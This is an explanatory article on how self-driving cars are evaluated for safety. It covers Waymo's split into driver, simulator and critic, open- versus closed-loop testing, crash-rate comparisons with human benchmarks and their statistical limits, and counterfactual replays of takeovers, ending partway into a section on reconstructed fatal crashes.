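# Separating driver, simulator and critic in the safety evaluation of self-driving cars

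## The three roles and how they fit together

In a self-driving car, computers do all the driving. They read the sensors, predict what other road users will do next, and steer and brake accordingly. Some companies already run such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles this way. Before each new version of the software goes out on public roads, the developer has to establish that it is safe enough. This is slow to do by road driving alone because the events that matter most are rare, so developers also stage them in simulation. They also need a way to tell good driving from bad over far more miles than people could watch.

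Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post, gave the three roles the names driver, simulator and critic. The driver is the complete self-driving system under test, including its sensors and software, whether it acts on the road or in simulation. The simulator replays recorded conditions or generates new ones for the driver to act in. The critic scores the driver's behaviour against safety requirements. Waymo's critic is a learned model, but a set of written rules, a model of a careful human driver or a panel of human raters can also fill the role. The abstract of a talk by Waymo's Chen Wu at the Embedded Vision Summit, a computer vision conference, describes the three as complementary parts of one safety evaluation.

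### One event, three roles

Suppose a self-driving car is driving on a motorway at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. A car travelling at 20 metres per second cuts in from the next lane, 15 metres ahead of it.

The driver has to respond to this in real time. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detect the other car, and half a second later it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 5 metres during that half second and by another 8.3 metres while the brakes remove the 10 metres per second of excess speed, which leaves 1.7 metres between the cars. The car has recorded the event, which won't appear in crash statistics because the cars never touched.

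Engineers can now load the recording into the simulator. The run has to begin a few seconds before the cut-in to give the driver time to perceive, decide and respond. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes a learned simulator for driving, sets up its test runs this way. The engineers can repeat the event with a newer version of the driver, on a wet road, or with a lorry close behind. If they shorten the gap to 12 metres, the same braking ends in a collision at a relative speed of 4 metres per second. Each run produces a record of positions and speeds, but no judgement of the driving.

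The critic scores the driving. A collision is easy to score, but the original event is harder because the car avoided contact while leaving very little room, and braking hard on a motorway endangers whoever is behind. Perhaps the other car had been drifting towards the line for a full second, and an attentive human would have slowed down sooner. Waymo tunes its critic to assess safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels, so a run without contact can still get a poor score.

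Some failures are not the driver's fault. If the simulator puts the other car 3 metres ahead, the two collide before the half second is up, and braking could not have prevented it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls this error a false rejection, because the car fails in a situation that it could not physically have handled. The paper also describes false acceptance, in which the car passes a test that is too easy to reveal anything. For example, a car that meets a green light at a distance where it can keep its speed will pass whether it drives well or recklessly.

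The simulator has to cover mild cut-ins as well as the hardest one that a car can survive. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems, and most did not behave consistently enough to justify skipping the milder cases. A driver that handles a gap of 14 metres may therefore still fail at 20.

### The same division in software testing and machine learning

Software testers have long divided their work along these lines. The program that they examine is the system under test, a test environment supplies it with inputs, and a *test oracle* decides whether the response is acceptable. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a work by William Howden in 1978. They define an oracle D as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and responses and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some sequences. A probabilistic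 oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. To say how good an oracle is, they compare it with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer:

- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts really is acceptable.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is acceptable.

In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete. When judging driving, an unsound critic passes dangerous driving and an incomplete one fails good driving. Passing dangerous driving is the worse error for safety, but a critic that failed every run would be sound and useless. Barr and colleagues also note that a person makes the final judgement where no automatic oracle is adequate.

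Researchers brought this scheme to driving well before Waymo's post. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) proposed a language for writing "scoring oracles", programs that turn the record of a drive into a number. Like the critic, these oracles can score drives from a simulator or a real road. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) built a test environment from a simulator, an oracle and a test case generator. The generator chooses the starting positions and speeds, and the simulator plays out what follows. Waymo's simulator role covers both tasks, and either can go wrong on its own. For example, a test with an impossible cut-in is bad even if the simulation is faithful.

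The three roles correspond to parts of the standard framework for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent receives the state of its surroundings S<sub>t</sub> at each time step t and chooses an action A<sub>t</sub> according to a rule called its policy. One step later, the environment returns a new state S<sub>t+1</sub> and a reward R<sub>t+1</sub>, a number that the agent learns to maximise over time. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), gives the probability of each combination of next state and reward. The driver corresponds to the policy, and the environment's function is split between the simulator, which produces the next state, and the critic, which produces the reward.

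The textbook always treats the reward calculation as external to the agent, even when it physically happens inside the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The critic belongs outside the driver for the same reason. The parallel is loose in two respects. First, the textbook counts a robot's sensors and motors as part of its environment, but a safety evaluation has to count them as part of the driver, since a lidar fault can cause a crash just as a bad plan can. Second, testers use an oracle to learn how the driver behaves, whereas a reward changes that behaviour. A critic used for both purposes ends up scoring a driver that was trained on its scores.

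### Waymo's version

Waymo derives all three roles from one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and is built for speed.
- The driving VLM, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes beside it may be clear, and this part can still prompt the car to turn round.
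- The world decoder takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, meaning planned paths with their timing, for the car itself.

Waymo trains the parts together. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which draws on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, explains that errors in the decoder's output send corrections back through both of the other parts. The parts pass along mostly embeddings, strings of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. The model also produces explicit descriptions, such as a list of objects and a layout of the lanes. These descriptions matter for evaluation because engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the encoder found all of it. Waymo also uses them to build simulated scenes efficiently and to give the critic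 something verifiable to score.

Waymo then adapts the foundation model to each role, producing three large "teacher" models. These are too big to run in a car in real time, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre. Waymo therefore distils each one by training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

| Role | Work of the teacher | Work of the student |
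|---|---|---|
| Driver | Generates safe, comfortable and lawful sequences of actions | Drives the car in real time |
| Simulator | Creates detailed worlds, including camera and lidar data | Runs simulations in very large numbers |
| Critic | Analyses driving, produces training signals for the student and builds evaluation datasets | Reads driving logs, picks out problem scenes and gives feedback on quality |

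Two loops connect the roles. The inner loop is reinforcement learning and takes place entirely in simulation. The driver acts, the simulator responds, and training adjusts the driver using rewards or penalties. The outer loop starts on the road. For the cut-in above, it would work as follows.

1. The critic goes through the logs of driving without a human and flags the late, hard braking.
2. Waymo generates a better response to the same event, such as easing off when the other car first drifts, and adds it to the driver's training data.
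3. The retrained driver meets the event in the simulator, and the critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo's safety framework, its approval process, has to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk before the new version goes into service.

Waymo reported that by August 2026 the critic was examining millions of road miles a week, as well as tens of billions in simulation. This loop uses the critic twice, first to find the fault and then to confirm the repair. A kind of bad driving that the critic cannot recognise would get past it both times. Waymo also takes reports from riders and local communities, which can reveal faults the critic misses.

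### The validation layer inside the car

The critic and the onboard validation layer both check the driving, but at different times. Waymo describes the validation layer as a separate, AI-based system that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. In the cut-in, the validation layer would act within the half second before the brakes came on, while the critic would review the event later from the log.

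The critic reads the log after the run, so it has a record of how the other car moved, while the validation layer has only predictions. NVIDIA uses similar hindsight in its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super. When the model labels recorded clips, it receives by default the path that the car went on to take. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) makes the same distinction between checking a run after it has finished and monitoring the system while it operates.

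In an evaluation, the validation layer counts as part of the driver, because the company deploys it on the road and a critic that scores the car's behaviour also scores the layer's interventions. How much protection the layer adds depends on where it gets its information about the car's surroundings. *AXE* (2026), a report on a competition entry tested in simulation, describes a trajectory filter that relies on the driving model's own forward view, so the filter can also miss an object that the model has missed. Waymo calls its layer independent, but its world decoder also produces signals for trajectory validation, which suggests that the layer is not fully independent of the model it checks.

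### Open loop and closed loop

A recording can be used to test the driver in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, the driver receives recorded data and proposes what it would do, but the recording continues unchanged. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay. In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the car according to the driver's action, works out what the sensors would now pick up, and passes that back to the driver for its next decision.

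Suppose a new version of the driver would respond to the cut-in by changing lanes instead of braking. An open-loop test typically measures displacement error, the distance between the planned and recorded positions, either averaged over the path or taken at its end. The lane change would score badly on this measure even if it were safe. The test also cannot show whether the manoeuvre would have ended well, because the recording continues with the car in its old lane. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop evaluation tests a system in situations that an expert driver got into, while closed-loop evaluation tests it in situations that it gets itself into. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that only closed-loop evaluation shows how small errors build up and whether the system can recover from them.

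The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) is a hybrid of the two. It generates new sensor views as the car moves, but the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. If the self-driving car brakes harder than it did in the recording, a lorry behind it will drive into it, and that collision is not evidence of how well the driver performs. Readers of any simulated result therefore need to check separately whether the sensor views follow the car's movements and whether the other traffic reacts to them.

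Open-loop tests remain common because they are cheap and easy to repeat, and their scores give some information about closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, with scores on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. Only eight systems had complete results on both. Their rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although some systems changed places. How far a system got along its route predicted closed-loop performance well (0.83). NAVSIM's collision measure, which matters most for safety, was a much weaker predictor (0.45), and with only eight systems, a figure that low is compatible with no relation. Very cautious systems ranked high in the open-loop test but lost points in the closed-loop test for driving slowly or running out of time.

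In NVIDIA's own tests, an open-loop score barely separated two models. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the best of six paths proposed by Alpamayo 2 Super was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded path, against 0.916 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The gap was wider in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, where Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and Alpamayo 1.5 Nano scored 1.37 ± 0.10 over 913 scenes, though the margins of error overlap.

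### Separate roles, shared models and makers

By definition, the three roles need not be three models, or the work of different teams or organisations. Waymo's driver, simulator and critic do different jobs, but Waymo developed them jointly and from the same foundation model. The company warns that without a discerning critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate critic reduces that risk, but its independence depends on what it shares with the driver. If both inherited the same error in estimating how far away a merging car is, for example, the critic could approve braking that it should flag.

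Other developers divide the work in similar ways but differ in how much the roles share. NVIDIA offers customers a single model, Alpamayo 2 Super, that can teach a driver, act as a critic or label data. Waabi, a Canadian company whose trucks run in Texas with safety drivers aboard, trains its driver in its own simulator before taking it onto the road, according to Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026). *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024), from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, proposes a foundation model of road behaviour specifically for validation, to help cover the range of situations that the driving software has to face in simulation.

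In some research, the driver and simulator already come from different makers. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a learned simulator and connects it to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 as the driver. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), KE:SAI trained a small camera-only driver in under a day and tested it in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, where it finished ahead of NVIDIA's own Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. Independent validation is also sold commercially. Foretellix's *NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super Raises the Bar for Autonomous Driving* advertises it to companies that build on NVIDIA's models, although the customer is the developer whose driver is under test.

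## Crash rates on public roads

The driver's record on public roads is the most direct evidence of its safety, and crashes are the part of that record that outsiders can check. Waymo publishes its crash record on its Safety Impact Data Hub web page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In late November 2026, the page still had no data after June. Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

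| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
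| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

For the first three rows, Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and the expected and observed counts are calculated from these. For example, 55 fewer serious crashes at a reduction of 94.8% implies 58 expected and 3 observed. Almost half of the injury crashes avoided were at intersections, and rear-end crashes make up almost half of those that remain.

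### How Waymo builds the comparison

Data on Waymo's crashes come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including very minor ones. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. A raw total, such as the 797 crashes in six months reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is therefore a poor measure of danger. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. Waymo (2025) said in its release notes that it would no longer compare property-damage crashes with a human benchmark, because no data on human drivers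 are collected under the new rule. The injury and airbag comparisons continue.

Waymo requests the police report on each candidate crash to identify serious injuries, because the figures for human drivers also use police severity ratings. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo lists the severity as unknown. Only three serious crashes are on record, so adding two more later would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

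To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo starts with state records of miles driven and police-reported crashes for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It then makes four choices that affect the result.

- **Vehicles, not crashes.** If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. The second figure is the fair comparison for a single fleet. In national data for 2022, this choice raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.
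- **Where the cars drive.** Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by its own share of miles there. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should face a benchmark of 4.8.
- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Each reported one therefore stands for 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the serious-injury or airbag benchmarks, which probably makes those comparisons slightly harder on its cars.
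- **Surface streets only.** Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It paused freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to the Arizona news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026).

Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

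These choices largely follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which researchers from Waymo, the insurance industry and universities published in 2025. It recommends counting the same kinds of crash outcomes and mileage for self-driving cars and human drivers, and accounting for geography, road type and operating conditions. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, which can mislead because the same increase can represent very different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash removes half of crashes, while going from 750,000 to 1 million removes 25%. The checklist is being developed into an international standard.

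Waymo's method has also been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the largest reduction was at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the current figure.

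### How much three crashes can show

Three is a small count, so chance could have moved it a good deal. Statisticians usually treat crash counts as following a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing k events when the long-run average is λ equals e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!. The exact 95% interval lies between two values of λ:

- The upper limit is the average at which three or fewer crashes would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025 gives λ = 8.77.
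- The lower limit is the average at which three or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.62.

These limits correspond to reductions of 85% and 99% from the 58 expected crashes. The calculation treats the 58 as exact, which is reasonable for random error because the human data cover billions of miles and add almost none. The benchmark could still be wrong for other reasons, but it would have to be 6.6 times the true value for the interval to include the human rate.

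### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the same federal reports but screened them differently. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents with a human driving, and events that were not really crashes. This left 736 crashes from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand.

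They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo's results varied by city: its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes.

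The screening depends on the researchers' judgement. By their percentages, police had some involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, but the researchers counted 159 as reportable. If Waymo's count were raised in the same proportion, its rate would still be 64% below the human rate.

A harder problem is that the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify the federal reports and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. The contact data showed the automated car striking the other party in 26 crashes, but the model, given the operator's text, classified only 7 of them that way. Teoh and colleagues had people read the descriptions, but those readers too had only the operator's account of many details. Two members of Teoh's team co-wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers, so their study is independent of Waymo's calculations but not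 of its data or the wider effort to agree on methods.

### Disputes over the benchmark

Waymo and IIHS arrive at almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, but from very different human rates.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
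| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, the rates still differ by more than a factor of three after the correction. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is the better match in principle, but the choice greatly affects the result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. With the corrected IIHS rate for that city, the expected total would be about 625 and the overall reduction 71%.

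Another objection is that robotaxis often have nobody inside, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with a person aboard, and 66% of crashes with human drivers. Occupancy therefore explained about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

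Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes are also down by 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats do not explain the overall result. Empty seats may still make the reduction in injury crashes look larger than it would otherwise be. If Waymo's cars had always carried someone, and injuries had become more common by the proportion Jang found, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would have been 72%.

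With both adjustments and no correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have about a third fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. This test is harsher than the evidence warrants, because human drivers do leave many crashes unreported. It suggests that Waymo does have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though the exact percentage depends on the benchmark.

### Newer cars and better drivers

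Critics also object to the human benchmark because it includes old cars and drunk or distracted drivers. Infobae cites critics who say that beating it mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's results might look less impressive against new cars with modern driver assistance. However, emergency braking can't explain most of the difference, because it mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, and Waymo's largest reductions are at intersections.

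Insurance data allow a direct comparison with newer cars. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, a rough measure of crashes where the insured vehicle was at fault. The first covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported a 76% reduction in property damage claims. The human baseline drew on more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, matched by postal code to the places where vehicles were kept.

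The second study, described in Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 9 property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and 2 bodily injury claims where they would have had 26. Both injury claims were still open at the time. The exact Poisson interval for two claims runs from 0.24 to 7.22, so the 92% reduction in injury claims could plausibly be between 72% and 99%. Against cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, only slightly smaller than against all cars. The newer-car objection is therefore weak for crashes that lead to claims.

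The studies do not separate careful drivers from drunk or distracted ones. Waymo replies that its benchmark is meant to measure how crash rates change when its cars join existing traffic. It adds that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so a crash rate for such driving is hard to calculate. Teoh and colleagues accept comparisons with all drivers and with careful drivers alone as legitimate, but stress that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a deployment safe.

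### Why deaths need so many miles

Fatal crashes are much rarer than injury crashes, so a short record without any is weak evidence of a low death rate. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is e<sup>−rn</sup>, which equals 5% when rn = 3.0. After n miles without a death, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

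Teoh and colleagues report that human drivers in the urban areas they studied, excluding freeways, were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. By the formula, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it had a lower rate. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

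The record now includes a fatal crash. Federal reports for September 2025 list the death of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then hit by another driver. The human benchmark counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one counts too. The required distance rises to 215 million miles with one fatal crash and 286 million with two. Waymo's total mileage is between those figures.

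Even so, the IIHS rate is probably too high for this purpose. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slower roads tend to have fewer deaths. If the right human rate were half as high, a fleet with one fatal crash would need 430 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes where it operates, and it publishes no separate figure for them. In the meantime, it cites simulated reconstructions of fatal human crashes, which are a different kind of evidence from crash rates on the road.

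Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have taken 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Commercial service has made 275 million miles reachable, but 8.8 billion is still more than 30 times Waymo's total.

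### What other companies publish

No other company publishes enough data for a similar analysis. NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned that the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

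California's regulators have released some mileage data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used it to compare crash rates in San Francisco, but had only about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. California has also long published disengagement reports, which list each time a human took over control of a test vehicle. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the reports cannot be used to rank companies, because each company chooses its own routes, vehicles and test strategy. A company that tests on harder streets can record more takeovers even if its software is better.

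Jang's study does not need the missing mileage because it compares the types of crashes that occur, not how many. It compares all operators' driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. In serious rear-end crashes, the automated car ran into the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into it, whereas for human drivers the two happen equally often.

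This fits the pattern in Waymo's data, but it is weak evidence about the other operators. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes under Jang's broader definition and all but one under the narrower definition. Without Waymo, the rear-end figure is 14 per 100, with an interval from 0 to 45. The mix of crash types also cannot show whether a company crashes more or less often than human drivers.

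### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's 271.3 million miles include those driven by every release (a specific version of the software and hardware) since its driverless service began. Pooling releases increases statistical power and is common in research on other safety technology, but a good long-run average can hide a recent release that performs badly.

In Phoenix, for example, Waymo's published rates imply about 40 injury crashes by the end of 2025 and 52 by the end of June 2026. That leaves 12 in the latest 23.5 million miles, or 0.51 per million, compared with 0.58 before. The exact interval for those 12 crashes runs from 0.26 to 0.89 per million, so the newer software could have been much better or noticeably worse. Human drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so even a half-year with none would not be convincing.

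The delay is longer for rarer events. In an earlier update, at 170 million miles, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. Suppose the whole fleet switched to one new release. The fleet would have to drive for about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that the release was better than human drivers. To show that the release was no worse than Waymo's past record of three such crashes, the fleet would have to drive another 271 million miles without one, which would take about 16 months. A release that doubled the rate of all injury crashes would stand out within about a month, but by then there would have been around 11 additional injury crashes.

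Waymo does not use the crash record to approve releases, but treats it as a later check on whether its safety framework worked.

A crash rate also does not show whether a crash was avoided because the driver anticipated the danger or because another road user swerved in time. The motorway cut-in that ended with 1.7 metres to spare would count as an uneventful mile, as would running a red light at an empty junction or blocking a street for ten minutes. Infobae reports a related criticism from Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who sees company dashboards as potential public relations material that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

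The comparison also omits some real crashes. Waymo excludes those in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed. For example, if a Waymo stops abruptly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the crash is not counted. This matches police data, which don't count untouched vehicles either, but the comparison therefore can't measure how often the driver contributes to a crash without contact. Finding such cases, and near misses like the cut-in, requires examining the recorded driving.

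## Replaying recorded events with a different outcome

Engineers can also replay a recorded event with one change, which is called a counterfactual simulation. For example, they can simulate what would have happened if a person had not taken the wheel, or if a self-driving system had been driving instead of a person who crashed. They then estimate whether there would have been a collision and how severe it would have been.

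The method's main strength is that it uses events that really happened. When a dangerous cut-in comes from a known number of logged miles, evaluators can estimate how often such events occur, whereas they would have to guess the frequency of an invented one. Waymo published two detailed studies of this kind in 2020 and 2021. They tested software from 2019 and early 2021, so both are now historical.

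### From a takeover to a simulated collision

When Waymo tests a car with a trained operator aboard, the operator can take over before a crash. This protects people, but it also hides what the driver would have done. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues explain how Waymo estimates the missing outcome in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020):

1. Engineers take a takeover from the log and restore the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before it.
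2. They remove the takeover. The software version that was driving that day receives the recorded sensor data and carries on.
3. The simulator moves the car accordingly and compares its path with the recorded paths of other road users. An overlap means a possible collision.
4. If there is an overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other person's recorded movement. After a response time, the simulated person brakes or swerves within human limits.
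5. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The model of human behaviour is needed because a takeover also changes what other people do. For example, if the operator kept the car moving, the driver behind never had to brake, so the recording cannot show how that driver would have responded.

Waymo uses the model only when the first comparison shows an overlap, so the model can rule out a possible collision but can't reveal one that the comparison missed. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some replays without contact might have ended in a collision if the other person had been distracted at the critical moment.

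Waymo can also rerun whole logs with a new software version, which is much easier to do on a large scale, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020). Replaying only the takeovers is more credible, because the software under test was driving the rest of the time.

### Takeovers during 6.1 million test miles

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove around Phoenix in 2019 with operators aboard. They also included 65,000 miles without an operator, up to September 2020. They counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation.

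| Estimated severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

None of the 47 contacts reached the two higher severity classes. Two of the contacts listed as simulated really happened, after a takeover. Replaying them without the takeover gave a worse result, so the study used the simulated result.

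Crashes between crossing or turning vehicles accounted for only one of the 18 actual contacts but 14 of the simulated contacts in the replays, including four of the five at airbag level. Of the actual contacts, 14 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car. A likely reason for the difference is that an operator can brake for a lorry that runs a stop sign but can do little about a car approaching from behind.

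Another road user had broken a rule or made an error in nearly all the events, including all eight at airbag level. The Waymo car's behaviour may still have contributed to some of them. In three events, one actual and two simulated, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car after it had stopped. Schwall and colleagues suggest that the car may have slowed and stopped in a way the person did not expect.

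Eight airbag-level events give a rate of 1.3 per million miles (exact 95% interval 0.56 to 2.6), compared with 0.29 per million in Waymo's rider-only record up to June 2026. Chance alone does not explain the difference, but it cannot all be attributed to better software, because the later miles include other cities and five of the eight earlier events depend on assumptions about what people would have done. Counting only the three actual airbag crashes gives 0.49 per million, which is statistically compatible with the later rate.

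Because 6.1 million miles are too few to judge severe crashes, Waymo turned to crashes that human drivers had already had.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running driverless taxis by the time of the study. Records were missing for 15 crashes, and one road had changed too much to simulate. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company also left out crashes its cars would not have faced in service at the time, such as those outside their operating area. This left 72 crashes.

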